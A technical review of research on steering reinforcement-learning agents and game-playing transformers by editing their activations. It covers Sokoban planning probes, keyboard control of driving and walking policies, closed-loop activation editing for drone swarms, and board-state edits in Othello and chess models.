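Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They then labelled every square with the direction of the agent's next move onto it and the direction in which the agent next pushes a box off it, using "never" for either label if that event did not happen in the rest of the episode.

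For each label, they trained a linear probe on the 32 cell-state activations at the square itself. Each probe chooses among five possible answers, so it has only 160 weights. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. In the second layer, the box probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each of the four directions. A probe on the raw contents of the same square scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

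That baseline is very weak, because it is hard to predict where a box will go from the contents of one square. When both probes covered the surrounding 3×3 squares, the raw baseline rose to about 0.4, while the cell-state probe stayed at 0.93 or slightly above. So the network had computed something about its future moves that a linear probe could not get from the nearby board. The predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn on the board, and they become more accurate while the agent stands still.

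### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether these predictions affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues added a probe's weight vector to the cell state at chosen squares:

g′ₓ,ᵧ = gₓ,ᵧ + wₖ

Here gₓ,ᵧ holds the 32 activations at square (x, y), and wₖ is the probe direction for answer k, such as "up" or "never". The edit raises the probe's output for that answer by ‖wₖ‖², whatever the output was before.

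The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to a target by either route. They made each set by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. At every step, they added the "never" vector to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent or the box had passed that point. An edit succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

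The control experiment repeated the edits with five randomly initialised probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives average success rates over five trained and five random probes, with standard deviations.

| Layer | Agent's route, trained | Agent's route, random | Box's route, trained | Box's route, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (±0.5) | 33.7% (±32.7) | 56.2% (±1.4) | 31.5% (±13.9) |
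| 2 | 90.1% (±1.9) | 29.8% (±36.8) | 72.7% (±1.1) | 30.9% (±25.8) |
| 3 | 98.8% (±0.0) | 27.8% (±37.9) | 80.6% (±2.4) | 4.1% (±5.4) |

The trained probes did better everywhere, but the random ones did surprisingly well. An average of 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 implies that at least one of the five random probes succeeded in about 69% of the levels or more. The levels probably make this easy, because they offer just two routes and the edit touches the squares of the shorter one. A vector that merely disrupts the plan there may be enough to send the agent the other way. The box result in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never produced it.

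As in language models, the edits worked best at moderate strengths. Adding direction vectors to more squares of the long route helped at low strengths and hurt at high ones. Leaving out the "never" vectors made the edits less successful, especially for the agent's route, where the drop was much larger than for the box's.

Bush and colleagues also decoded the plan four steps into edited episodes, and in their examples it had switched to the long route. This is partly guaranteed at the edited squares, since adding a probe's vector raises that probe's output. The plan decoded at the unedited squares is better evidence that the network had built a new plan around the edit.

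In another test, steering improved the agent's play. The test used 200 further levels in which a box stood beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target lay at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target permanently blocks the corridor. Without steering, the agent made this mistake every time, although it solved most of the levels if it had to wait a few steps first. Adding a vector for stepping into the corridor, or for pushing the first box aside, let it solve levels without the wait.

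The best layer depended on the vector. In layer 2, the agent-movement vector was highly successful, while the box vector did no better than a random one. In layer 3, the box vector worked much better than the agent-movement vector. Simply damaging the activations would seldom improve an agent's play, although here anything that delayed the first push might have helped.

### The smallest edit that changes a probe's output

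Handcrafted levels with two routes are an easy test. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used standard levels from the hardest set available, which a player can't solve greedily. They trained their own DRC for 2 billion steps on small colour images of the board. Each of their probes also works on a single square, but it uses the hidden state and cell state of all three layers, a total of 192 activations.

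Instead of adding a fixed vector, they looked for the smallest edit that would bring the probe's output up to a chosen value α. With h for the activations and p for the probe direction, the problem is to

minimise ‖h′ − h‖² subject to h′ · p ≥ α

Moving at right angles to p makes the edit larger without changing the output, so the smallest edit must lie along p. Adding t times p raises the output by t‖p‖², and the rise needed is α − h · p. The solution is therefore

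h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p)

Because of the maximum, the formula changes nothing if the output is already at least α. Suppose p = (3, 4), so that ‖p‖² = 25, and α = 30. If h = (1, 0.5), the output is 5, and the formula adds p once, which gives (4, 4.5) and raises the output to 30. If the output were already 29, the formula would add only 0.04 of p, whereas the simpler method that Bush and colleagues used would add all of p and overshoot to 54. For probes with several possible answers, Taufeeque and colleagues also set the outputs for the other answers to zero.

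They then counted how often an edit changed the agent's behaviour as intended. Averaged over about 24,000 edits, those using the box-direction probe succeeded in 49.3% of cases and those using the agent-direction probe in 7.1%. The agent-direction probe was still a fairly good predictor, with an F1 score of 72.3 out of 100, compared with 86.4 for the box-direction probe. Another probe, which predicted which box the agent would push next, had an F1 of 74.2, but edits using it succeeded in 5.5% of cases. The two low success rates serve as a rough control for the box-direction probe, because they show that an edit of this form doesn't usually produce the intended move by itself.

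Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the box edits seemed to work only when the new move would not obviously ruin the level. They therefore calculated a best-case score, which tries all three alternative directions and counts a success if any of them works without trapping a box. By this measure, the success rate rose to 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe.

Much of that rise comes from having three chances. If three independent attempts each had a 49.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 87% of cases. With a 7.1% chance each, at least one would succeed in 20%. The best-case scores are close to what we would expect from the averages alone, so although they are consistent with the idea that the agent resists ruinous pushes, they add little evidence for it.

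### Why agent directions scored 99% in one study and 7% in the other

The edit itself is an unlikely explanation. Taufeeque and colleagues report that they needed their more precise method to get any effect on hard levels, so adding a fixed vector would presumably have scored even lower.

The levels differ more. Bush and colleagues gave the agent a second route that also solved the puzzle, so following the edit added only a few steps. On a hard level, many alternative moves make no progress or make the level unsolvable. The studies also measured success differently. Bush and colleagues kept editing during the episode and checked which route the agent had taken by the end, so the edit had many steps to take effect. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a particular change of action at a particular moment.

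The number of edited squares probably matters too. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square of the box, target or agent and left the rest of the old plan in memory. They suggest that the contradictory information on other squares made the network malfunction. Bush and colleagues' earlier experiment without the "never" vectors supports this explanation. When they edited only the long route and stopped suppressing the short one, success fell, and it fell most for the agent's own path, where the two studies also disagree most.

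The two studies also use different agent labels. Bush and colleagues' label describes how the agent arrives at a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' describes how it leaves. Bush and colleagues tested both and found the leaving direction moderately harder to decode from a single square.

Finally, an agent direction matters only while the agent is walking freely. When the agent is about to push a box, the plan for the box largely determines where it steps. The levels for testing the agent's route had all the boxes in one region, and the agent chose its path before reaching them, while it was still walking freely. Taufeeque and colleagues sampled moves from all stages of play, including pushes. In their own simple test levels, an agent-direction edit controlled which of two equally good paths the agent took to a box.

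### Editing single channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network without probes in a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels of the hidden state, 32 in each layer, and found that many represent a direction of movement. They call these path channels. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel, for example, means that the agent will push a box right from that square, though in some channels the sign is reversed. Of the path channels, 20 track boxes, 10 track the agent, and 29 combine several directions.

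The earlier study had already found hints of this. Single channels predicted the next action about as well as probes did, and sparse autoencoder features did slightly worse.

Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the later move until the agent has made the earlier one. To test whether the channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what each channel carried over from the previous step, so that the network had to recompute it from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6% when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5% when they did it to the other 37 channels. It fell by 41.3% when they erased a random 37 of the path channels, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

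They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action. The table compares the results with the best-case scores of the earlier probes.

| Target of the edit | Probe | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 82.5% (±2.5) | 86.3% (±2.1) |
| Agent movement | 20.7% (±0.7) | 53.2% (±2.1) |
| Box and agent movement together | – | 88.1% (±1.9) |
| Next action, at the agent's square | – | 98.9% (±0.4) |
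| Next action, across the whole board | – | 99.7% (±0.2) |

The channel scores also count a success if any alternative action works, so the probe averages of 49.3% and 7.1% aren't comparable to them. Even the best-case figures aren't a perfect match, because the probe tests used hard levels, while the 2025 study used medium ones unless it states otherwise, and medium levels may leave the agent more harmless alternatives. The 3.8-point advantage for box movement is therefore too small to mean much.

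The gain for agent movement is too large to dismiss in the same way. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute it to how probes learn: training rewards a probe for using any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely correlate with the plan, so part of the edit goes to channels where it does nothing useful. The layout of the channels may add to the problem, because many of them store a square's move one square away, for instance up or to the left. A probe that reads a single square misses some of that information, and an edit at that square can't change it. The researchers corrected for these shifts when they labelled the channels.

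Agent movement still scored much lower than box movement, and the researchers note that they did not exclude moments when the agent was pushing a box. The scores are also inflated because one success in three attempts was enough to count. If the attempts were independent, 53.2% would correspond to a success rate of only about 22% per attempt.

### Does changing the next action change the plan?

The highest-scoring edits provide the least evidence about the plan. In this network, the box plan shapes the agent's path, and a group of four channels then picks out the move at the agent's current square. Four more channels spread that move across the whole board, where the final layers convert it into an action. Editing these last channels is close to overwriting the output. A success rate of 99.7% confirms that the researchers labelled the channels correctly, but the plan that produced the original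 move remains in the earlier channels. By the standards set out at the start, this edit changes the next action, but there is no evidence yet that it changes an episode.

Editing a plan should also affect moves that the researcher didn't edit. The 2025 study offers some evidence for this by tracing how the plan forms. The network extends short path segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a segment runs into a wall, the channel takes a negative value there, which spreads back along the segment and erases it. When two directions compete at one square, the stronger activation suppresses the weaker one.

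Taufeeque and colleagues disrupted the erasing step by making the negative values at walls positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall and never found the correct one. They repeated the edit at moments, taken from 512 levels, when a planned move was fading next to a negative value. The edit kept the move from fading in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. Editing one square therefore changed the plan at the next, although the researchers measured the stored plan and not the agent's behaviour.

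The later study also found two routes for the same box active together until one suppressed the other, whereas in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had found no sign that the network holds several plans at once or compares their value. An edit to a planned route therefore has to outcompete any alternatives the network is building at the same time.

All these edits change how the agent pursues its goal, not the goal itself. In Bush and colleagues' levels, the agent still put every box on a target but took a longer route. The closest thing to a goal edit used a probe that Taufeeque and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict which target the agent would fill next. The probe's F1 score was 54.3, and editing along its direction worked in 4.6% of cases on average and 13.2% at best. Even a successful edit would change only the order in which the agent fills the targets.

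### What happens when the edit stops

Most edits to this agent's plan did not last after the editing stopped, although edits to a recurrent network's memory can. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped enforcing an inferior plan, the agent usually found and followed a better one. In one nearly empty level, they used the box-direction probe to steer the agent for the first four steps, and it moved as directed. On the fifth step, without the edit, it switched to a shorter route.

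The edit's effect lasted when the agent had no better path to switch to. In a level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent took three steps right, then turned back and went left. After an edit on the first step, it went directly along whichever path the researchers had chosen.

This may be because the current board feeds into every layer at every step and keeps starting new path segments from the boxes and targets. A better route can therefore reappear after an edit has suppressed it, and it replaces the edited route if its activations grow stronger. When two routes are equally good, a small edit is enough to determine which one the plan uses, and that route then suppresses the other.

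However, the agent doesn't always switch to a better route. Bush and colleagues removed a wall in the middle of an episode to open a shorter path for a box. The agent changed its plan in three of their five examples and kept the old one in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for alternatives.

If so, an edit should last longer when it leaves the network with a nearly finished plan, and one case from the 2025 study fits this. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes for the same box into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network completed both, then kept the longer one and deleted the shorter. When the longer route was left three squares short instead, the network kept the shorter one. The network normally finds short routes because they take fewer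 steps to complete, so starting with a long route partly built can make it settle on that route. This was a single level, but the researchers edited only the starting state.

The high success rates on the handcrafted levels don't show how long a single edit lasts, because Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" vectors at every step. This suppressed the short route for the whole episode.

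## Do fixed steering vectors work on policies that control movement?

The maze and Sokoban agents choose among a few discrete moves. A policy that drives a car or flies a drone outputs continuous quantities, such as steering angle or rotor thrust, many times a second, so a small shift in every output accumulates in the vehicle's speed and position. Researchers have steered such policies by editing their activations, but in most of the successful cases a person, a feedback controller or a second network kept adjusting the edit.

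### Activating units from a keyboard

Li, Peng and colleagues made reward-trained driving and walking policies controllable from a keyboard in *Human-AI Shared Control via Policy Dissection* (2022), which predates the maze experiments. They borrowed the idea from neuroscience experiments in which electrically stimulating a primate's motor cortex produces particular movements. They looked for the one unit in the policy network that corresponds to each attribute of movement, such as speed or turning rate.

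They found the unit by comparing frequencies. They ran the policy for five episodes and recorded every unit's output and every movement attribute over time. They then cut the recordings into overlapping windows of 64 steps and used a Fourier transform to measure how strong each frequency was in each window. With S(d, ω|x) for the strength of frequency ω in window d of recording x, the mismatch between a unit z and an attribute s is

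D(z, s) = Σ [S(d, ω|z) − S(d, ω|s)]²

summed over windows and frequencies. The unit with the lowest average mismatch became the handle for that attribute. Because S ignores exact timing, a unit can match even if its output runs ahead of the movement or behind it. Li and colleagues used the timing separately to work out whether a positive output would increase the attribute or reduce it.

They steered by replacing the unit's output with a constant for as long as they wanted the behaviour to last. Some behaviours needed several units. To make Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot that had learned only to move forward, do a backflip, they activated the units for height, pitch and knee force together.

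The main test was in simulated driving. The policies had trained on 50 maps with light traffic, and the 20 test maps had about three times as many cars, plus traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. A policy trained with PPO reached its destination in 75% of test episodes and had 3.37 collisions per episode. When people activated its units at difficult moments, it succeeded 95% of the time with 0.05 collisions per episode, and they pressed keys on fewer than three steps per episode. People who drove the whole way also succeeded 95% of the time, with 0.47 collisions per episode. A policy trained with a different reinforcement learning algorithm also improved from 75% to 95% with human help. In another test, a four-legged robot that could sense only its own body walked 2.6 times as far among obstacles with a person's help, almost as far as a robot trained there with vision.

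These constant edits control movement, but the person decides when to start and stop them. The driving experiment also had no comparison in which people activated randomly chosen units. A skilled driver might score well with any unit that reliably swerves the car, so the scores are weak evidence that frequency matching finds the best units.

In a test on ANYmal, another four-legged robot, Li and colleagues replaced the person with a PID controller, a standard device that computes its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. The controller repeatedly adjusted the output of the unit for turning based on the difference between the robot's actual and desired headings, so the unit's output was no longer constant. The robot turned to face a given direction about as precisely as when it received turning commands through its normal input.

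### Exaggerating danger to avoid collisions

Later work on quadrotors replaced the person with small networks. *Latent Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) started from a policy that flies eight drones to their goals across a 10-metre room full of obstacles. The policy had learned with PPO from a reward for progress and penalties for collisions. Each drone runs the same network on its own observations. Separate encoders process the drone's state, its two nearest neighbours and the nearby obstacles. The network joins their outputs into a layer of 30 activations, which later layers use to compute the thrust of the four rotors.

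At every step, a classifier checks whether the activations resemble those recorded up to 250 steps before a collision. If they do, a second network predicts the activations ten steps closer to a crash, and these replace the current ones. The later layers then receive activations from a more dangerous situation than the real one, so the drone takes evasive action earlier. Like subtracting the cheese vector, this seems more like giving the agent a false belief than changing its goal.

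Das and colleagues tested the method on 2,600 starting configurations in which the unedited policy always had at least one collision. The method reduced total collisions from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 of the flights had none. The share of drones that reached their goals without colliding rose less, from 58% to 64%. The researchers also tried the usual language-model approach of finding sparse autoencoder features associated with danger and changing their strengths. That left 2,896 collisions, and the results varied greatly with the settings. The researchers suggest that danger is spread over many features, some of which also carry information about the drone's own motion.

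The choice of configurations makes every method look more effective. The simulator was deterministic and the unedited policy crashed every time, so almost any change to the flight path had a chance of avoiding a crash. Even compressing and rebuilding the flagged activations reduced collisions to between 3,355 and 3,766 with two of the three techniques tried, though the third raised them to 37,749. The autoencoder features cut collisions by about half, but without a random-vector control, that reduction is hard to attribute to the features themselves. The 90% drop is much larger than any other method's, and a clear reduction remained when the researchers restored the simulator's random noise.

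The edit also worked best when it replaced only the activations for neighbours and obstacles. When Das and colleagues replaced the whole layer, including the part for the drone's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951, or 26 per flight. A drone can't stay stable with wrong information about its own motion. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten led to 60,547 collisions.

The researchers then ran the method on small Crazyflie drones, where it added less than a millisecond per step. In flights with one drone and with four, the drones hit obstacles under the unedited policy and avoided them under the edited one. The researchers present these flights as demonstrations and don't report a collision rate.

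### Letting a second policy choose the edit

The same group later gave the drones new tasks in *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (2026). In the first task, each drone had to follow a velocity profile from a separate planner. In the second, the drones had to fly in two groups of four, each forming a square with 0.5-metre sides. In the third, they had to stay out of view of surveillance cameras, which were not part of the original training. The group again used the frozen quadrotor network and edited the first layer that combines all three kinds of information.

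The method, called CLAE, begins with a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer's activations. For each task, the researchers computed the correlation ρ between each feature's strength and a measure of behaviour, such as velocity or how closely the drones' positions formed a square. They repeated this on several parts of the recorded flights and scored feature j as

score(j) = mean |ρⱼ| − standard deviation of |ρⱼ|

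A feature needs a correlation that is both strong and consistent to score well. CLAE edits only the features with the highest scores, changing the strength ℓ of each one to

ℓ′ = mℓ + c

If ℓ = 0.2, m = 1.5 and c = 0.05, the new strength is 0.35. Because the autoencoder's decoder is linear, the edited activations are

x′ = x̂ + Σ [(mⱼ − 1)ℓⱼ + cⱼ] dⱼ

where x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activations and dⱼ is the direction belonging to feature j. The directions are as fixed as any steering vector. Only the strengths change.

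A small steering policy chooses m and c for every feature at every step. Its inputs include the current feature strengths, its previous edit and task information such as the gap between actual and target velocity or the positions of teammates. The original network stays unchanged, and PPO trains a separate steering policy for each task, with a reward for doing the task and a large penalty for crashing.

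The researchers kept m between 0.5 and 10 and c between −0.1 and 0.1. Steering policies without suitably bounded outputs pushed the activations beyond the range that later layers handle reliably, and the drones crashed often. Editing all 30 activations directly, instead of a few features, left only 66.6% of formation flights collision-free.

### Two steering methods from robot models

Das and colleagues compared CLAE with two methods from earlier work on vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models. One adds a constant multiple of a single autoencoder feature's direction to the activation (x + αd). The other uses a linear probe and makes the smallest edit that moves the probe's output towards a target, much like the edit Taufeeque and colleagues used in Sokoban. All the methods edited the same layer of the same reward-trained policy, so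 the comparison directly tests whether the techniques transfer. Each row of the table averages 1,000 episodes.

| Task | Method | Task error | Collision-free | Success rate | Final distance to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity | Unedited policy | 0.322 m/s | 99.0% | 88.8% | 0.457 m |
| Velocity | Fixed autoencoder direction | 0.305 m/s | 99.0% | 88.2% | 0.559 m |
| Velocity | Linear-probe edit | 0.294 m/s | 99.0% | 83.6% | 0.593 m |
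| Velocity | CLAE with m only | 0.318 m/s | 98.8% | 86.1% | 0.501 m |
| Velocity | CLAE | 0.085 m/s | 98.7% | 89.9% | 0.456 m |
| Formation | Unedited policy | 0.280 | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.271 m |
| Formation | Fixed autoencoder direction | 0.466 | 22.3% | 0.0% | 3.713 m |
| Formation | Linear-probe edit | 0.315 | 95.8% | 97.2% | 0.483 m |
| Formation | CLAE with m only | 0.276 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 0.242 m |
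| Formation | CLAE | 0.086 | 98.5% | 99.4% | 0.281 m |

The fixed direction reduced the velocity error by 5% but made formations much worse. No drone succeeded, and they finished an average of 3.7 metres from their goals in a 10-metre room. The steering must have been too strong as well as constant, because a strength close to zero would have given nearly the same results as the unedited policy.

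The velocity task was also an unfair test of a fixed direction, because the target velocity changed during the flight and a constant vector can't adjust to that. Flying 20% slower throughout would have been closer to how people use steering vectors in language models, but the table doesn't show whether a fixed direction could do that.

The linear-probe edit varies with the state, since its size depends on the probe's current output, but it did only slightly better, so state dependence isn't enough. The drone's velocity is one of the network's inputs, and a probe may just find where the network stores the measured velocity. Raising that value would be like making a car's speedometer read too high, which leads the driver to slow down. A later section explains why a direction that predicts a quantity need not control it.

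CLAE with only the multiplier m had the same reward training and changed its edit at every step, yet it performed barely better than the unedited policy. This is probably because most features of a sparse autoencoder are zero at any moment, and multiplying them by m leaves them at zero. Adding the offset c can make them nonzero.

### Why a constant push can fail in a closed loop

Suppose two drones should fly 0.5 metres apart, but the gap between them is 0.7 metres. A steering vector closes the gap by 0.02 metres per step. After 10 steps the spacing is correct, but the vector stays on and the drones collide 25 steps later. If they start only 0.3 metres apart, the same vector increases the error from the first step and they collide after 15 steps. The two cases need corrections of opposite sign, so no constant vector is right for both.

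Let e be the difference between the actual and desired gaps, b the effect of the push in one step, and w any other drift, such as wind. If the policy does nothing about the gap, then

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ + b + w

and after T steps the error is e₀ + T(b + w). The push works in the long run only if it cancels the drift exactly. If it misses by 0.005 metres per step, the error grows by half a metre in 100 steps.

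A state-dependent edit could instead remove a tenth of the current error at each step:

eₜ₊₁ = 0.9eₜ + w

Without drift, an initial error of 0.2 metres in either direction shrinks to about 5 millimetres after 35 steps. With an uncorrected drift of 0.005 metres per step, the error settles at 0.05 metres.

The hypothetical racing car in the first section settled closer to the kerb instead of continuing to drift, because its policy already corrected its distance from the kerb. A constant push can therefore produce a stable change in something the policy regulates, but its effect accumulates in anything the policy doesn't regulate. The quadrotor policy had learned to reach goals without collisions, but not to keep a set distance from its teammates.

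The ANYmal test is consistent with this explanation. A constant output from the turning unit makes the robot keep turning, so getting it to face a particular direction required a controller that reduced the output as the error shrank. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) makes a similar criticism of adding a fixed vector to robot models. Because the vector doesn't change with the current activation, it can oversteer when the feature is already strong enough.

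*Words in Motion* (2024) used fixed vectors to raise and lower the speed that a transformer predicted for vehicles in recorded traffic. In one example, raising the speed also changed the predicted route to fit the lanes. But the network only forecasts movement, so its errors never alter its next input, and the experiment can't show what happens when they do.

### Constant vectors that survive the loop

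Some constant vectors do work over whole episodes, but a difference of means failed in one grid world test. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) trained a small network in a grid world with an upper and a lower route to a goal. The unedited policy took the upper route 43% of the time. Adding a difference of means, computed from successful trips by each route, gave 41%, no better than the 45% from a random vector.

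They attribute this to the network's lack of memory. At the fork, it receives the same observation whichever way it will go, so its activations are identical and their difference is zero. The averages differ only because of squares the agent visits after choosing. The mouse's cheese vector avoided this problem because it was computed from two different observations.

Poupart and colleagues instead built a vector from the actions:

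v = E[(Gₜ − b(oₜ)) ∇ₕ log π(aₜ|oₜ)]

The gradient is the change in activations h that would make the chosen action more likely. Gₜ is the subsequent reward for the desired behaviour, and b is a baseline that reduces noise. The average is a single vector, and adding it in every state raised use of the upper route to 82%. A vector for the lower route raised that route's use from 57% to 83%.

A vector of this kind also worked in a football simulator, where it raised one team's completed passes from 6 to about 30 per match, compared with 5.6 for a random vector. The numbers varied a great deal between matches. Both games use discrete actions, and a constant push can make the policy pass more often while still letting it choose when. Keeping a square formation is different because it requires opposite corrections from one moment to the next.

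Fixed steering vectors have also worked in driving. *Latent-Centroid Steering* (2026) computes one shift vector in advance for each navigation command and adds it to the activations of a driving model. This improved both driving score and success rate on 220 simulated routes. The model learned from a driving dataset rather than from reward, and it outputs a path and a speed instead of pedal and wheel positions. PID controllers turn the path and speed into movements of the car. Because the controllers correct moment-to-moment errors, the vector can stay constant while a command applies.

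### Steering or an extra controller?

CLAE is harder to classify than these constant vectors, because a separate policy, trained by reward, decides on every edit.

A vector trained with rewards is still a steering vector in the ordinary sense if the same numbers go into the network whatever the input. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studies language models in which reinforcement learning trained only one such vector per layer. Earlier work had found that these vectors can match the performance of fully tuned models.

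*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) uses PID control to adjust the edit based on the remaining error in the activations. This variation doesn't matter much, because the controller only moves the activations toward a target, and the rest of the network determines how that affects behaviour.

CLAE's steering policy does more than that, because it works out what the drone should do. This is clearest in the camera task, where the frozen network receives no information about cameras and so can't contain a direction for avoiding them. The researchers instead selected features related to sideways motion, heading changes and clearance, and gave only the steering policy a local map of distances to the cameras' range. CLAE then cut exposure to the cameras by 68%, while the success rate fell only from 92.4% to 91.2%.

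For comparison, Das and colleagues also built a conventional add-on controller that learns corrections to the rotor thrusts. It has the same task inputs, reward, training algorithm and amount of training as CLAE. The main difference is that the conventional controller adds its output to the motor commands, while CLAE puts its output into the features of an inner layer. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a 2026 paper on larger robot models, calls the reward-trained version of its method a controller.

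CLAE is therefore closer to training an additional controller than to steering a language model, though that controller moves the drone through the original network's features. The poor result from editing raw activations suggests that those features help, but the benefit could come from the chosen directions or from having fewer numbers to control. Running CLAE with the same number of randomly chosen features would distinguish between these explanations. If the random features worked as well, CLAE's success would have little to do with the concepts that the correlations picked out.

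## Are transformers trained on game records easier to steer than networks trained by self-play?

Most of the reward-trained policies described so far differ from language models both because they aren't transformers and because they didn't learn by predicting recorded sequences. Board games help separate these two differences. Some transformers have learned Othello or chess by predicting the next move in game records, much as a language model predicts the next word. The chess program Leela Chess Zero also uses a transformer, but it learned from games it played against itself.

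Self-play training combines trial and error with prediction. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains that Leela picks each move of its training games with a tree search. One output of the network, the policy head, suggests which moves to explore, and another, the value head, predicts how the game will end from each position the search reaches. In this kind of training, the policy head learns to match the search's choices and the value head learns from the results. Leela's network therefore learns to predict a player that is always trying to win, while a network trained on human games also has to predict blunders.

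### How Othello-GPT represents the board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of opposing discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, without the board or the rules. Its most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02% for a model whose training games never started with one of the four possible opening moves.

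The researchers then tested whether probes could read the board state from the model's activations. A linear probe that labelled each square as black, white or empty got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the error rate of about 27% for an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly, which would have made simple steering vectors less likely to work.

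The linear probes' low accuracy turned out to be caused by the labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move. A linear probe then reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with 75% when the labels were "black" and "white".

The choice matters because a linear probe can't work out a disc's colour from whether it belongs to the player about to move and which colour that player has. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let p be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m and p are equal. Suppose a linear probe computes the score am + bp + c, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The scores for the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1,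 −1), add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, even though one can read m.

High probe accuracy still needs a baseline, because the move list alone reveals much of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with summaries of the move list. The richest summary gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. With this baseline, the evidence that the model computes the board is strongest when discs are coded as "mine" and "yours". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe works even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

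### Changing which moves are legal

Nanda and colleagues also edited the model's representation of the board. They turned an opponent's disc into the current player's by adding the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They erased a disc by adding the "empty" direction. They then compared the model's N most probable moves with the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors.

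Across 1,000 positions, changing a disc's owner reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 without an edit to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Li and colleagues' earlier method, which repeatedly adjusted the activations using the gradient of a nonlinear probe, averaged 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same tests. The baseline is the unedited model, not a random vector. This matters less than in the two-route Sokoban levels because a random vector is very unlikely to produce exactly the legal moves of a board chosen in advance.

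The edits work best when applied at several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which successive layers build and use the board. One layer may be enough to read the board, but if an edit changes only one layer, later layers can still draw on older information.

More recent work steers a model's representation of the rules as well as the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained one transformer on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the outermost two trapped discs change colour. Many move sequences are legal in both games but lead to different boards. Board probes trained on one game could edit the model's representation of the board in the other nearly as well as probes trained on that other game.

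Chawla and colleagues traced the choice between the two games to three connected components in the fourth and fifth layers. They steered these components on ambiguous sequences and measured how the model split probability between moves legal only in standard Othello and moves legal only in the variant. Standard Othello's share was 0.48 without steering, 0.68 when they steered towards standard Othello, and 0.01 when they steered towards the variant. As a control, they steered another attention head in the fifth layer along its own learned direction, and the share stayed at the baseline. This control is stricter than steering with a random vector, because its direction also came from the difference between the games.

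The best layer to steer depended on which two games the model had learned. With standard Othello and a very different variant, steering worked at the second and third layers and had almost no effect at the fifth.

These edits don't always work well on transformers trained by prediction. Li and colleagues trained a second Othello-GPT on about 112,000 games from human championships, and its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' method worked poorly on that model. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a later finding that the model treats the same board as different states when different openings lead to it. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones makes most of the games it produces invalid.

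### A chess model that estimates its players' skill

The championship games differed from the random ones in number and style, so either difference might explain the failure. Karvonen (2024) trained transformers with 8 and 16 layers for *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, using 16 million human chess games, about 120 times as many as in the larger championship collection. The models processed each game as text, one character at a time. Linear probes on the larger model identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with 74.7% for probes on an untrained copy.

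Karvonen then edited the model's internal board to delete a piece that the model was about to move. This raised the share of the larger model's moves that were legal on the board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Training on human games therefore doesn't prevent board edits from working, if there are enough games. As a side effect, the edit made the positions of other pawns less distinct. In the smaller model, editing one layer at a time succeeded in 7.7% to 85.5% of cases, depending on the layer.

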